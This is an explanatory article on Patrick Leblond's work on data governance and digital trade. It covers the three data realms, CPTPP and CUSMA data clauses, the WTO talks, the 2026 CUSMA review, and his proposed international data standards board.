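# Patrick Leblond on international AI cooperation, data governance and digital trade

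## Leblond's background and the division of the world into data realms

Patrick Leblond is a scholar of international political economy at the University of Ottawa who studies the rules countries make for trade, money and, since the late 2010s, data. In digital policy, he is best known for arguing that trade agreements are a poor place to settle how governments regulate data, and that countries with shared standards should form an area where data moves freely. Most of this work concerns data and trade. He discusses artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as one of the things firms build from data, and only occasionally as a subject of its own.

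Leblond began his career in business, working in accounting and auditing at Ernst & Young and in consulting at Arthur Andersen and SECOR, according to CIRANO, a Montreal research centre where he has been a fellow since 2008. He has degrees from HEC Montréal, Lund and Cambridge, and a doctorate from Columbia. He taught international business at HEC Montréal before moving to Ottawa, where he is an associate professor and holds the CN–Paul M. Tellier Chair on Business and Public Policy. He is also a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. He still held the Ottawa posts when he and Mark Camilleri advised the Canadian government on a possible treaty with the European Union (EU) in *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025). Camilleri is president of the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association,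 and Leblond sits on its advisory board.

Leblond's early research was about European money and banks. The *Patrick Leblond* page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists articles from 2004 onward on the transition to monetary union, the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, financial integration and the logic of a banking union. The first article listed there on data is from 2018, and he wrote it with Susan Ariel Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University.

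In a chapter of *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, Leblond compares digital trade with trade in financial services. Treaties that open financial markets usually contain a "prudential carve-out", which lets a government keep rules that protect depositors or the stability of its banks even where those rules hinder foreign firms. The main world agreement on services does not define "prudential", but finance has internationally agreed standards, and some treaties, such as the one between Canada and the EU, use them to judge whether a measure is reasonable. Digital trade agreements contain a similarly vague exception for public policy, but there are no agreed standards for applying it. Much of what Leblond has since proposed for data is an attempt to supply such standards.

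### The terms of the debate

A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from a computer in one country to a computer in another. Digital trade is the buying and selling of goods and services by digital means. When someone subscribes to a foreign company's film service, the subscription is digital trade, but the viewing records sent back to the company's servers are a data flow that nobody has bought or sold. *Data Is Different* (Aaronson, 2018) cites a US Department of Commerce finding that three of the four types of cross-border data flow involve no transaction. This is one reason trade law, which deals with imports and exports, is poorly suited to data.

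In the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), a set of seminars for Canadian officials, Leblond distinguished between personal data, confidential business data, public data, the aggregated data that firms use for analytics and AI, and the signals that machines send one another. The readings an aircraft sends to its manufacturer, for example, raise few of the concerns that a health record does.

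Personal data protection means the rules on how organizations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. It may protect privacy or security, but it may also keep out foreign competitors, which is why trade negotiators took an interest.

Most of the world's governments negotiate trade rules and bring disputes over them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its talks on electronic commerce aim for a plurilateral agreement, meaning one among some members that others can join. Eleven Pacific countries signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in March 2018, after the United States abandoned the original version. The treaty took effect that December, with Canada among the first members. The Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which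 Americans call USMCA, replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Leblond explains in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations* that CUSMA's digital chapter builds on the CPTPP's, and that the most detailed proposals in the WTO talks came from these two chapters.

### Three data realms

Aaronson and Leblond (2018), in *Another Digital Divide*, begin their explanation of why governments divide over data with economics. Data-driven services have economies of scale, because a firm with more data can offer a better and cheaper service. Strava, a fitness network that Aaronson uses as an example, lets runners compare themselves with others around the world, so each new runner makes it more useful to the rest. Firms also gain economies of scope when they use the same data for several products. Google Maps, for example, records where people go as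 well as giving directions, and those records can also be used in advertising.

A firm that can draw data from a large territory therefore starts with an advantage, and a government that wants such firms has a motive to enlarge that territory. Aaronson and Leblond argue that the United States, the EU and China have each done this through both domestic and foreign policy, creating three "data realms", each a zone where one major power's approach to data prevails.

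In a 2020 seminar, Leblond described how each realm works, placing the United States and China at opposite ends of a spectrum and the EU between them. The United States prioritised free cross-border data flows and promoted them mainly through trade agreements. The prime example was CUSMA, which protects the movement of data and commits Canada and Mexico to the American approach. China regulates data independently at home, under its Cybersecurity Law and behind the Great Firewall, its internet filtering system. It extends its approach abroad through the Digital Silk Road, which overlaps with its Belt and Road investments. The EU governs personal data at home under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It extends its approach abroad through adequacy decisions, which establish that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without further safeguards.

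The three realms differ in their legal basis. China and the EU each have a body of law that applies whether or not other countries agree to it. The American realm, as Leblond described it, rested on treaty commitments, so it depended on the US government continuing to support them.

Aaronson and Leblond call every other country a rule taker. These countries adopt a larger power's rules to gain access to its market. A country that wants personal data from Europe has to bring its law close to the GDPR. The bargain with the United States takes place in trade negotiations. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University who spoke at the same seminar, gave the fullest account of how a smaller country loses that bargain. Haggart compared it to the WTO's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, in which governments accepted strict rules in exchange for gains elsewhere, without much understanding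 of what they were signing. Australia expected to become an intellectual property superpower, but the rules strengthened those who already owned the property, mainly American companies. Haggart thought CUSMA was repeating this with data. Unlike NAFTA, CUSMA also has a sixteen-year sunset clause with a review after six years, so the United States can reopen the question of market access whenever it dislikes a Canadian policy.

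Aaronson and Leblond saw the split as both a threat and an opportunity for the WTO. If each realm spreads its own rules, the WTO may lose its ability to govern trade in data. But the split also puts pressure on the three powers to look for common ground, presumably because none of them can get its firms into the other two markets without some accommodation, and the WTO has procedures for negotiating one. Other members also gain a reason to write new rules.

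The threat now looks more real than the opportunity. Aaronson told the same seminar that, by 2020, 85 countries were negotiating on e-commerce without agreeing on what it was or what counted as a barrier to data flows. Many had no data-driven industry and little experience of governing one. Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023), in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, find the same three-way split and call the positions "irreconcilable", which leaves little room for a deal at the WTO. Aaronson has kept more faith in the WTO than her co-author Leblond has. In *Americans Benefit from WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data*, published by Tech Policy Press, she argues that data flows need internationally accepted rules and that, like it or not, the WTO is where some 90 governments are negotiating them. Leblond turned to what governments were doing outside the WTO.

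### The digital noodle bowl

Countries were signing agreements in groups of two or three. Leblond calls the result the "digital noodle bowl", a term he borrows from the trade policy specialist Stephanie Honey. It adapts "spaghetti bowl", the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's phrase for the overlapping trade deals of the 1990s. The change from spaghetti to noodles reflects the shift in the centre of activity from the Atlantic to the Indo-Pacific.

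Leblond (2022), in *Is the New US-Led Data Privacy Forum Just Another Noodle*, examined the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan set up in April 2022. The forum promotes a certification scheme from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional forum that includes China. Under the scheme, approved outside bodies certify that a company's privacy practices comply with its rules. Only 49 companies had certificates at the time. The US commerce secretary called the launch historic, but Leblond saw nothing historic in promoting a scheme that already existed. Greenleaf, in *Global CBPRs*, largely agreed, finding few differences from the old APEC rules and noting that two of the nine economies in the old scheme, Mexico and Australia, had not joined.

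Leblond thought the forum's purpose was to serve a strategy towards China. Moving the scheme out of APEC excluded China and let countries outside the region join. The United States could have rejoined the Pacific trade pact, or entered the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. But the Biden administration did not want to give Republicans an issue to campaign on before the midterm elections, and China had applied to both agreements. Members that admitted the United States quickly while China's application waited would have risked retaliation from a major trading partner. Washington therefore created a new forum, which added to the existing set of overlapping arrangements.

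A year later, in *Governing International Digital Trade*, Leblond (2023) argued that the agreements multiply because governments follow two different logics. Under a geoeconomic logic, a country acts mainly in response to what other countries do, while under an industrial logic it acts to make its own economy more competitive, with limited regard for the others. Leblond rejects the more obvious explanation, that the WTO has no comprehensive deal on digital trade, because bilateral and regional deals also multiplied in the 1990s, just after governments had concluded the agreement that created the WTO.

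The paper classes Canada and Japan as geoeconomic. Canada wants to stay close to the United States while depending on it less, and Japan wants to check Chinese dominance of the region while still doing business with China. New Zealand and Singapore are classed as industrial because they sign early to influence the rules and position their economies. The EU and China are mixed cases that first focused on their home markets or companies and later began reacting to others. The paper is a short discussion piece that classifies countries by interpretation and offers no test that could show a classification to be wrong. The classification can also depend heavily on the starting date, as the American case shows. In June 2023 Leblond classed the United States as geoeconomic. A commentary later that year described it as starting with an industrial logic, defending its firms' access to foreign markets,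 and turning geoeconomic only in the previous couple of years.

Leblond's concern about the noodle bowl is that it raises companies' costs. A company that sells online in ten countries has to find out what each requires on privacy, data transfers, cybersecurity and technical standards, and some of those requirements conflict. Much of the expense is fixed. Legal advice costs about the same for a company with twelve employees as for one with twelve thousand, but the larger company can spread that cost over more sales. Leblond and Camilleri add that the complexity makes it more expensive for digital businesses to enter new markets, when the ability to do so cheaply is their main attraction.

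The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Leblond and Camilleri put no figure on the cost. Research by Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel, which Leblond cites elsewhere, finds that restrictions on data flows reduce trade in digital services, but that finding is not about overlapping treaties. The argument is also in tension with the fact that trade agreements bind governments, while firms have to obey national law. Leblond himself suggests that the binding clauses may go unheeded because business cannot keep up with them, and notes that no government had yet brought a dispute under one. If he is right, the treaties themselves can hardly be a heavy burden. The stronger version of the complaint is that dozens of agreements leave national rules as far apart as before, and small firms bear the cost of the differences. Morita-Jaeger, Borchert and colleagues (2024) come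 close to this in *Interoperability of Data Governance Regimes*, where they describe such agreements as a major tool against regulatory fragmentation but say their number has become a problem.

Neil Desai, an executive at the Canadian software company Magnet Forensics, told the 2020 seminar that the obstacles his firm met at home and abroad were in procurement, legal review and operational decisions, which trade agreements barely touch.

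### The American retreat

On October 25, 2023, the United States told the WTO that it no longer supported provisions to promote the free flow of data across borders or to protect source code. Its support for such provisions had defined the American realm. The Office of the US Trade Representative said it wanted to leave room for domestic debates about how to regulate the digital economy.

In *After USTR’s move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*, Leblond describes the reaction as shock. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups protested to the White House's security and economic councils. An alliance of start-ups and small firms also protested, arguing that localization rules hurt them more than their bigger competitors, who can afford the expense. The alliance has a stake in the outcome, but its argument supports Leblond's point about size.

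The decision fits neither of the two logics well. American business opposed it, so it was hardly an industrial strategy, and it did not respond to any move by China or the EU. The administration said it did not want trade commitments to prejudge domestic laws on privacy, AI and online content that Congress and regulators were still debating. Leblond had been warning since 2019 that such commitments could limit Canada's ability to regulate in these areas, and the United States, which had written them, now had the same worry about its own laws.

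Leblond concluded that a WTO agreement had become more likely, because the United States had stopped insisting on provisions on data flows and source code and so ended its deadlock with China. But he expected the agreement to do little for digital trade. He also thought new American laws might end up close to those of Canada, Europe and Japan, which would make a common data area easier to build. He believed this depended on the Democrats keeping the White House and gaining ground in Congress in 2024, but they lost the White House.

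Leblond and Camilleri wrote in 2025 that the United States had "returned to a non-interventionist/free-market approach" to AI under the second Trump administration, while the EU had become the first jurisdiction to regulate it by statute. But a government can leave its own companies alone and still restrict where data goes. Aaronson had made that point about the first Trump administration, which tried to ban Chinese apps while its negotiators at the WTO were calling for the free flow of data.

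The 2023 announcement also left existing treaties unchanged. CUSMA's data clauses still bind its three members. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, treats agreements modelled on those clauses as still constraining governments that want to regulate data. The American realm therefore still exists, at least on paper, even though the United States has abandoned the policy that created it.

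The idea of rule takers needs more revision. Three small economies created DEPA, and China, one of the supposed rule makers, asked to join it. The South Centre's paper compares three models of digital trade rules that do not match the three realms. The models come from CUSMA, the South American bloc Mercosur, and the agreement between the EU and New Zealand. Smaller countries can evidently write treaty text, but it is less clear that they can change who profits from data, and the 2018 diagnosis holds up better on that point. IISD (2026), a Canadian-based institute for sustainable development, still describes a "data divide" in which value accrues unevenly and poorer countries negotiate from structural weakness.

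In 2020 Leblond placed Canada between the American and European data realms and wondered how long it could stay compatible with both. Balsillie Papers' *Code Before Clause* finds that regulation in the two realms is diverging and that CUSMA already limits what Canada can do. The EU decides whether Canada keeps its adequacy status, and Leblond and Camilleri consider its future uncertain because Ottawa has repeatedly failed to modernize its privacy law.

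## What CPTPP and CUSMA let Canada regulate

When Canada, Mexico and the United States began renegotiating NAFTA in 2017, they planned to reuse the data rules of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the treaty that became the CPTPP after the United States left. In *NAFTA is the Wrong Venue to Govern Digital Trade*, Aaronson and Leblond (2017) accepted binding rules but objected that three countries were too few. China had about 731 million internet users, compared with some 400 million in North America, and China's rules were gradually becoming global norms. Aaronson and Leblond wanted the NAFTA countries, the EU and the remaining TPP members to negotiate a "digital free-trade zone" that built on the TPP's chapter on electronic commerce. Governments could still restrict data flows where necessary to protect privacy, public health, public morals, national security or social stability.

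Two years later, Leblond saw that same TPP chapter as a problem. In *Digital Trade at the WTO*, a 2019 CIGI paper, and in the 2021 book chapter that grew out of it, he examines how far the CPTPP and CUSMA limit the laws Canada can pass. In May 2019, the Canadian government had published a Digital Charter, ten principles meant to build public trust in the digital economy. Leblond concludes that the treaties could negate the laws needed to carry out such a charter, and he objects that nobody can tell whether they forbid those laws until a dispute panel rules.

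### The clauses

Article 14.8 of the CPTPP requires each member to have a legal framework protecting the personal information of people who use electronic commerce. It sets a minimum and lets each country choose its approach. Article 14.11 requires members to allow cross-border data transfers, including transfers of personal data, when a business from another member needs them for its operations. Article 14.13 rules out data localization by forbidding governments from requiring firms to use or locate computing facilities on their territory as a condition of doing business there. Article 14.17 forbids governments from demanding source code as a condition for importing or selling software.

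The chapter exempts government procurement and any information held by a government or on its behalf, so Ottawa can keep federal records in Canada. Leblond adds that the government could open public data for uses such as training AI and still control where the data goes.

The position of the provinces is less certain. The exemption covers information held by a "Party", which the CPTPP defines as a state or separate customs territory. Leblond asked trade lawyers on Twitter whether this included provincial bodies, and the law professor Debra Steger replied that a hospital or university is a person or an enterprise. If so, a provincial hospital's records might fall outside the exemption. But the prohibitions also apply to a "Party", so if the definition is too narrow for provinces to get the exemption, they might not be bound by the rules either.

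Articles 14.11 and 14.13 of the CPTPP both contain an exception for a "legitimate public policy objective", which the agreement does not define. To qualify, a measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, be a disguised restriction on trade, or restrict data more than the objective requires. A panel decides whether a measure meets these conditions, and it could rule against a sincere privacy law because a less restrictive one would have worked. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian agreement that includes China, instead lets each government decide what is necessary.

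CUSMA's digital chapter follows the same plan, with changes that mostly narrow a government's room.

| Subject | CPTPP | CUSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | 14.8: members must have one | 19.8: same duty, with a list of principles; limits on personal data flows should be necessary and proportionate to the risk |
| Data transfers | 14.11: free for business purposes, with a public policy exception | 19.11: same rule, with a stricter exception |
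| Localization | 14.13: banned, with a public policy exception | 19.12: banned, with no exception in the article |
| Source code | 14.17: no forced access to mass-market software; governments may require changes to code | 19.16: covers all software and its algorithms; regulators may obtain code for a specific investigation; silent on changes |
| Platform liability | No clause | 19.17: platforms not liable for content their users create |

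### A consent rule for personal data

In April 2019 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada proposed that companies obtain people's consent before sending their personal data abroad. Canada had relied instead on accountability, under which a company remains responsible for data it passes to a contractor. The office thought the proposed rule was compatible with Canada's trade obligations. The law professor Michael Geist, whom Leblond cites, was less sure, because a trade panel might find that requiring consent restricted data transfers more than necessary if accountability had protected privacy for years without it.

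Because the rule restricts data transfers, it would fall under Articles 14.11 and 19.11, and Canada would have to rely on the public policy exception. Privacy should qualify as a legitimate objective. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), the government's official reading of CUSMA, gives privacy and security as its two examples of such an objective. That reading does not bind a panel, but the United States could hardly argue that privacy is an illegitimate aim when Article 19.8 requires all three countries to protect it and lists "choice" among the principles for doing so. The dispute would be about whether Canada had restricted transfers too much.

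CUSMA restricts Canada more here than the CPTPP does. Leblond focuses on the words "necessary and proportionate" in Article 19.8, but the parties only "recognize the importance" of that standard. A footnote to Article 19.11, in the treaty text published as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), looks like the bigger obstacle. It denies the exception to any measure that treats data transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Under the 2019 proposal, a Toronto retailer would need its customers' consent to use a cloud company with servers in Ohio, but not one with servers in Canada. Canada could avoid the footnote by requiring consent for every transfer to an outside processor, domestic or foreign, but that would burden far more companies.

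A panel would hear the case only if another government brought it. Leblond notes that the CPTPP also lets investors bring claims against states. Neither route was needed, because the commissioner's office reframed its consultation in June 2019 and put less emphasis on consent.

### Security-critical data in private hands

Leblond's other example is data that matters to national security but belongs to a private organization, such as an electricity company's records of its network. If Ottawa ordered the company to keep these records on servers in Canada, the order would breach the CPTPP's localization ban, but Canada could invoke the public policy exception. CUSMA's ban, in Article 19.12, has no exception. Unless the company holds the data on the government's behalf, Leblond writes, Canada would technically have to let it store the records in the United States, where the authorities could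 gain access under laws such as the USA PATRIOT Act.

CUSMA has other exceptions that could allow data localization besides the exemption for government data, which Leblond calls the only one possible. Global Affairs Canada points out that the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which apply across much of the agreement, can justify measures on where computing facilities are located. These are based on the exceptions in the WTO's agreement on services, which cover public morals, health and the enforcement of privacy laws, among other things. Article 32.2 covers essential security and applies to the whole agreement. It lets a country take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This leaves most of the judgment to the government taking them, so Canada probably has the most freedom to localize data on security grounds.

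The missing exception matters more for aims that neither article clearly covers. If Canada wanted to require local storage to develop its own technology industry, or to reassure the public about a data-sharing scheme, it would have few exceptions to rely on. It could still offer subsidies or tax credits to firms that keep their computing in Canada, which Global Affairs Canada considers lawful.

The objection that the exceptions leave enough room to regulate is therefore right about security and plausible about privacy. To answer it on privacy, Leblond relies on the legal scholars Andrew Mitchell and Neha Mishra, who warn that the WTO exceptions are narrow and that panels may apply them strictly. In their 2025 CIPS brief, Leblond and Camilleri still argue that the two treaties limit localization and consent rules, though only "in principle".

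CUSMA's chapter on financial services provides a more precise exception. Canada requires its own banks and insurers to store copies of their records in the country. To implement CUSMA, it let eligible foreign institutions keep their records entirely abroad, provided the banking regulator has "immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access" to them. If the regulator thinks it lacks such access, it can order the institution to keep copies in Canada. The regulator must give that order if the finance minister considers it in the national interest. A bank can therefore find out in advance what it has to do. This supports Leblond's view that agreed standards work better than a general appeal to public policy, although here the standard came from a trade agreement.

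### Source code, algorithms and platforms

Governments may want to see source code to find out why a program denied someone a benefit or steered an autonomous vehicle into a wall. Law professor Teresa Scassa, whose work Leblond draws on, argues that regulators need this access to assess how well an algorithm performs and whether it is biased. The CPTPP's source code protection covers only mass-market software and excludes software used in critical infrastructure. CUSMA has neither limit and also protects algorithms expressed in the code.

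In return, CUSMA, unlike the CPTPP, lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure. If a lending program appears to turn down applicants from one neighbourhood, a Canadian regulator can open an investigation and demand the code. Its legal position would be weaker if it required every foreign supplier to submit code for audit before selling in Canada, since that would make access to the code a condition of sale.

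Stuart Trew of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of the agreement, told members of Parliament that CUSMA makes such access "difficult or potentially impossible", according to openparliament.ca. That overstates the restriction, because the agreement permits access for investigations. The clause may also matter less for AI than for older software. How a machine-learning system behaves depends largely on its training data and the numerical weights it acquires in training, and the treaty does not mention either. A regulator can also test a system without seeing its code, by feeding it cases and examining the results.

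Leblond worries more about what happens after an audit. Under the CPTPP, a government may require a company to modify source code to comply with domestic law. CUSMA omits this permission, and Leblond fears that the United States or Mexico could challenge an order to correct a biased algorithm as protectionism. But CUSMA's Article 19.16 only prohibits governments from forcing companies to transfer or give access to their code, so a challenge to an order to change a program would have to rest on another clause, such as the ban on discriminating against foreign digital products. An order that applied equally to Canadian software would be hard to challenge on that ground. Canada can probably still order such changes, though the lack of explicit permission in CUSMA might discourage a cautious regulator.

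Leblond considers CUSMA's Article 19.17, on platforms, the most important difference between the two treaties. It prevents governments from holding social networks and search engines liable for what their users post, as Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act does. Leblond expects it to make laws against online disinformation harder to write. Global Affairs Canada is less concerned. It says the article concerns civil liability, leaves room for measures against harmful content, and required no change to Canadian law. Some American politicians shared Leblond's concern, including Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, who tried and failed to have the article removed because it might obstruct reform of Section 230.

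### The talks at the WTO

Leblond examined these clauses closely because they might have become the model for a much larger agreement. In April 2019, China, the EU and the United States submitted proposals to the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, which Leblond places on a spectrum from independent national data protection to free data flows. China, closest to national data protection, proposed ways to make online commerce easier and said that data flows needed "more exploratory discussions" before negotiation. The United States, closest to free data flows, submitted a text that closely followed CUSMA and reproduced its article on platforms in full. The EU, in between, proposed unrestricted data flows but added that nothing in the agreement should affect individual members' privacy safeguards.

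The American and European texts both provided for free data flows but differed on who could judge a privacy law. The American text let a panel decide whether a restriction was necessary and proportionate, while the EU wanted to decide that itself. Leblond objected to leaving this decision to "unelected and unaccountable" panellists. He wanted data regulation taken out of the WTO talks, so that the WTO would handle trade in digital goods and services and a separate standards body would handle data.

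Negotiators did drop data flows, though for other reasons. The United States withdrew support for its own proposals in October 2023, and in July 2024 the three countries convening the talks, Australia, Japan and Singapore, published a final text. It covers topics including electronic signatures, spam and customs duties on electronic transmissions, but has no rules requiring free data flows, banning localization or protecting source code. The United States still did not endorse it, and India opposed adding it to the WTO's agreements.

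This was a loss for firms that wanted protection against localization, such as the start-ups that had protested in 2023, because common standards that might exist one day do not help them now. The US International Trade Commission put a high value on binding rules, estimating that CUSMA would add $68.2 billion to the American economy after six years, much of it from reduced uncertainty about digital trade policy. Lester (2019), in *Will the New NAFTA Boost Digital Trade?*, was sceptical because the equivalent rules for goods took decades to develop.

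Experience so far gives some support to the sceptics. Leblond had already noticed the lack of disputes in 2023, and no panel is known to have ruled on these clauses since. The clauses may still have deterred governments from proposing some localization laws, but there would be little evidence of that.

### From too strict to too weak

Leblond was much more positive about CUSMA in *The USMCA and digital trade in North America*, an essay for the Brookings Institution (Leblond, 2022). He described its digital chapter as the most advanced in any free trade agreement at liberalizing digital trade, and as a strong basis for cooperation. He estimated that trade in digitally ordered goods and services within North America could be worth up to $250 billion, but this assumes that a tenth of online sales cross a border and that a quarter of those stay on the continent.

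The essay's main proposal is a North American Digital Trade Council, led by ministers, with its own staff and budget. It would work on internet infrastructure, cheaper cross-border payments and common privacy standards. Leblond says CUSMA calls on the three countries to set up such a forum, though the treaty's wording is only that they "shall consider" one. He concedes that an earlier North American business council failed and that a Canadian-American body on regulation had limited effect.

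In the earlier work, Leblond feared that CUSMA's clauses would stop governments from regulating data. Here he doubts that they are sufficient to stop national and provincial laws from obstructing data flows. The two worries are compatible if the problem is that the clauses are vague, because a vague clause may deter cautious governments from regulating without stopping those determined to do so. Leblond proposes common standards as the remedy in both cases. But the change of emphasis makes it harder to say how much the treaties constrain Canada.

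Leblond also suggests in the essay that if Congress repealed Section 230 while Canada and Mexico made platforms liable for what users post, Meta could escape liability in both Canada and the United States by serving Americans from Canada and Canadians from the United States. The three governments would then have to delete CUSMA's article on platforms at one of the agreement's scheduled reviews.

### The 2026 review

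CUSMA's first review was due on July 1, 2026, when relations between Ottawa and Washington were at a low point. A month earlier, in *The CUSMA Game of Chicken* (2026), a commentary on the blog of the University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies, Leblond set out three possible outcomes. The countries could agree on a revised treaty and renew it for sixteen years. They could fail to agree, in which case the existing text would continue with annual reviews until it expired in 2036. Or the United States could withdraw on six months' notice. Leblond thought the second was the best Canada could hope for, because the Trump administration wanted a revised treaty that kept tariffs and benefited the United States at Canada's expense. The commentary covers tariffs and bargaining but not data rules.

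The United States chose the second outcome, annual reviews instead of renewal to 2042, as Bergeron (2026) reported in *LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S. opts for annual CUSMA review*. The digital chapter remains in force and unamended.

Tariffs have put more pressure on Canada's digital laws than trade dispute panels have. According to Trew, American business groups argued that Canada's digital services tax and its Online News Act violated CUSMA. The United States requested formal consultations over the tax in August 2024, citing the treaty's services and investment chapters. Canada dropped the tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks, before any panel had ruled on it. In July 2026 the White House threatened new tariffs, and talks on a smaller deal to avoid them failed in August. By November the United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on about US$20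 billion of Canadian goods, as Mendoza (2026) reported in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*.

In CIPS's *Canada Didn't Chicken Out. We Did the Right Thing*, first published in August 2026, Leblond defended the government's refusal to concede more. He wrote that Canada would have become more dependent if it had made concessions such as giving large American technology companies unfettered access to its digital markets, including government contracts. CUSMA's digital chapter does not cover government contracts, where Canada's right to require local data storage is clearest.

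## The proposal for a single data area and a standards board

Leblond's alternative to settling data rules in trade treaties starts from what he and Aaronson call the data trilemma. Aaronson and Leblond argue in *A Plurilateral “Single Data Area” Is the Solution to Canada’s Data Trilemma* (2020) that a country can have only two of three things it may want at once: data that moves freely across its borders, its own data protection regime, and an environment in which people, firms and governments trust that their data is safe. The piece summarizes a paper they published with CIGI in 2019. They adapted the trilemma from the economist Dirk Schoenmaker, who argued that countries cannot combine financial stability, financial integration and national financial policies.

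### Two out of three

If Canada wrote its own rules and insisted on a high level of trust, it would have to control what data left the country, and data would flow less freely. A strict Canadian law on health records, for example, would do little to protect a patient whose records had gone to a country without such a law.

If Canada kept its own rules but let data go anywhere, trust would suffer. Leblond told the Canada School of Public Service seminar that a country may have very good regulations, but it cannot know how others will treat its data once the data leaves. His examples were the American attempt to ban TikTok and fears about what the Chinese company Huawei might do with data.

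To have both free data flows and trust, Canada would have to give up a purely national regime and either adopt another power's standards or agree on common ones with other governments. Aaronson and Leblond think it has to do so because its population is too small to generate all the high-quality data its economy needs, so it cannot close its borders to data, and because people and firms will not take part in a data economy they distrust.

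In practice, the trilemma looks more like a trade-off than a rule that one goal must be given up entirely. Canada has its own privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), and an EU adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow in from Europe, so it partly achieves all three goals. Leblond could answer that Canada has already given up part of its independence, because its law must stay close enough to the GDPR to satisfy the European Commission, which can withdraw the adequacy status. Even so, Canada's law can differ from the GDPR. Adequacy is still a limited solution, because it covers only personal data coming from Europe and doesn't protect Canadian data sent to the United States.

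Trust is the vaguest of the three goals. Canadians keep giving their data to Google and Facebook, which earn billions of dollars a year from them, as the trade lawyer Barry Appleton points out in the Balsillie Papers. Either Canadians trust these companies, or distrust keeps fewer people out of the data economy than the argument assumes.

### How the area would work

Aaronson and Leblond proposed a single data area, a group of countries that would share common data standards and let all personal and non-personal data move freely among them. If a record had the same protection in Osaka as in Ottawa, sending it abroad would not reduce trust. They wanted Canada to build the area with the EU, Japan and the United States. Any other country willing to adopt and enforce the standards could join, with financial and technical help if it needed it.

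Leblond worked out the details in his 2021 chapter of *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*. An International Data Standards Board would write standards covering the whole life of data, from consent and collection through storage and analysis to disposal. National data protection authorities would implement them, and a country without such an authority would have to create one. The WTO would remain responsible for trade in digital goods and services.

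The heads of the national authorities would meet at least once a year to set the board's priorities, admit members and punish those that broke the rules. They would also appoint an executive committee to write the standards, with subcommittees on subjects such as privacy, audits and data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf. Each member would have one vote in the committees it sat on. The national authorities would lend experts, so the permanent staff could be small.

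The board would regularly assess each member and publish the results. If a country failed to enforce the standards, the board could publicly warn it, suspend it or finally expel it, and the other members could restrict the data they sent there. They could restrict only the kind of data at issue, so a country with poor protection for health records might still receive readings from aircraft engines.

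This is much more demanding than the OECD's privacy guidelines or the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which Leblond mentions as weaker alternatives. It also gives data protection authorities a job many of them are not equipped for. They know about personal data, but the area would also cover industrial readings and confidential business records.

Canada's existing treaties could also conflict with the proposal. If the United States joined and then fell out of good standing, the other members could restrict data transfers there, but CUSMA would still require Canada to allow them unless an exception applied. Agreed standards could help Canada defend a restriction, but Leblond concedes in a footnote that a trade panel might ignore them. In a dispute over Argentina's treatment of foreign financial services, a WTO panel declined to judge the country's reasons against international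 standards.

### The comparison with finance

The board is modelled on finance, where governments already separate trade from regulation. The WTO's services agreement covers trade in financial services but largely leaves out capital flows, and other bodies write the standards for banks and markets. Leblond wants the same division for data, with data flows treated like capital flows.

Robert Fay of CIGI had already suggested copying the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and reports to the leaders of the G20. Leblond thought this was the wrong model, because the Board leaves the writing of standards to other bodies and answering to heads of government limits its independence. He preferred to copy the bodies that write the standards.

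The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, brings together central bankers and bank supervisors from the G20, Hong Kong and Singapore. It publishes proposed rules for comment and decides by consensus. Its decisions have no legal force, so members have to implement them at home. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, also publishes drafts for comment. The board's parent foundation found that 144 of 166 countries required its standards for all or most listed companies and financial institutions.

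Leblond draws on the legal scholar Chris Brummer to explain why countries follow rules they could ignore. Regulators want to remain part of the group, and a country looks like a risky place to do business if a standards body names it as non-compliant.

The best evidence that a club can change its members' laws comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members oversee more than 95 percent of the world's securities markets. In 2002 it adopted a memorandum on sharing information for enforcement and let regulators sign only after checking that their national laws allowed them to cooperate. In 2010 it decided to put members that had not applied by 2013 on a watch list. It later offered them technical help, and eventually took away their votes and suspended them from committees. Leblond's design includes several of these steps.

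But the memorandum had a narrow purpose. Securities regulators already agreed that fraud was wrong, and needed the legal power to exchange files about it. A data board would have to settle what counts as consent and who owns data. The EU, which treats privacy as a fundamental right, approaches these questions differently from the United States.

Market pressure would probably be weaker as well. Investors avoid badly supervised banks because they could lose money. But a country with lax data rules might attract companies, and the people harmed by a leak would have no investment to withdraw. The board would have to rely on the threat of suspension, which would deter countries only if the area is large.

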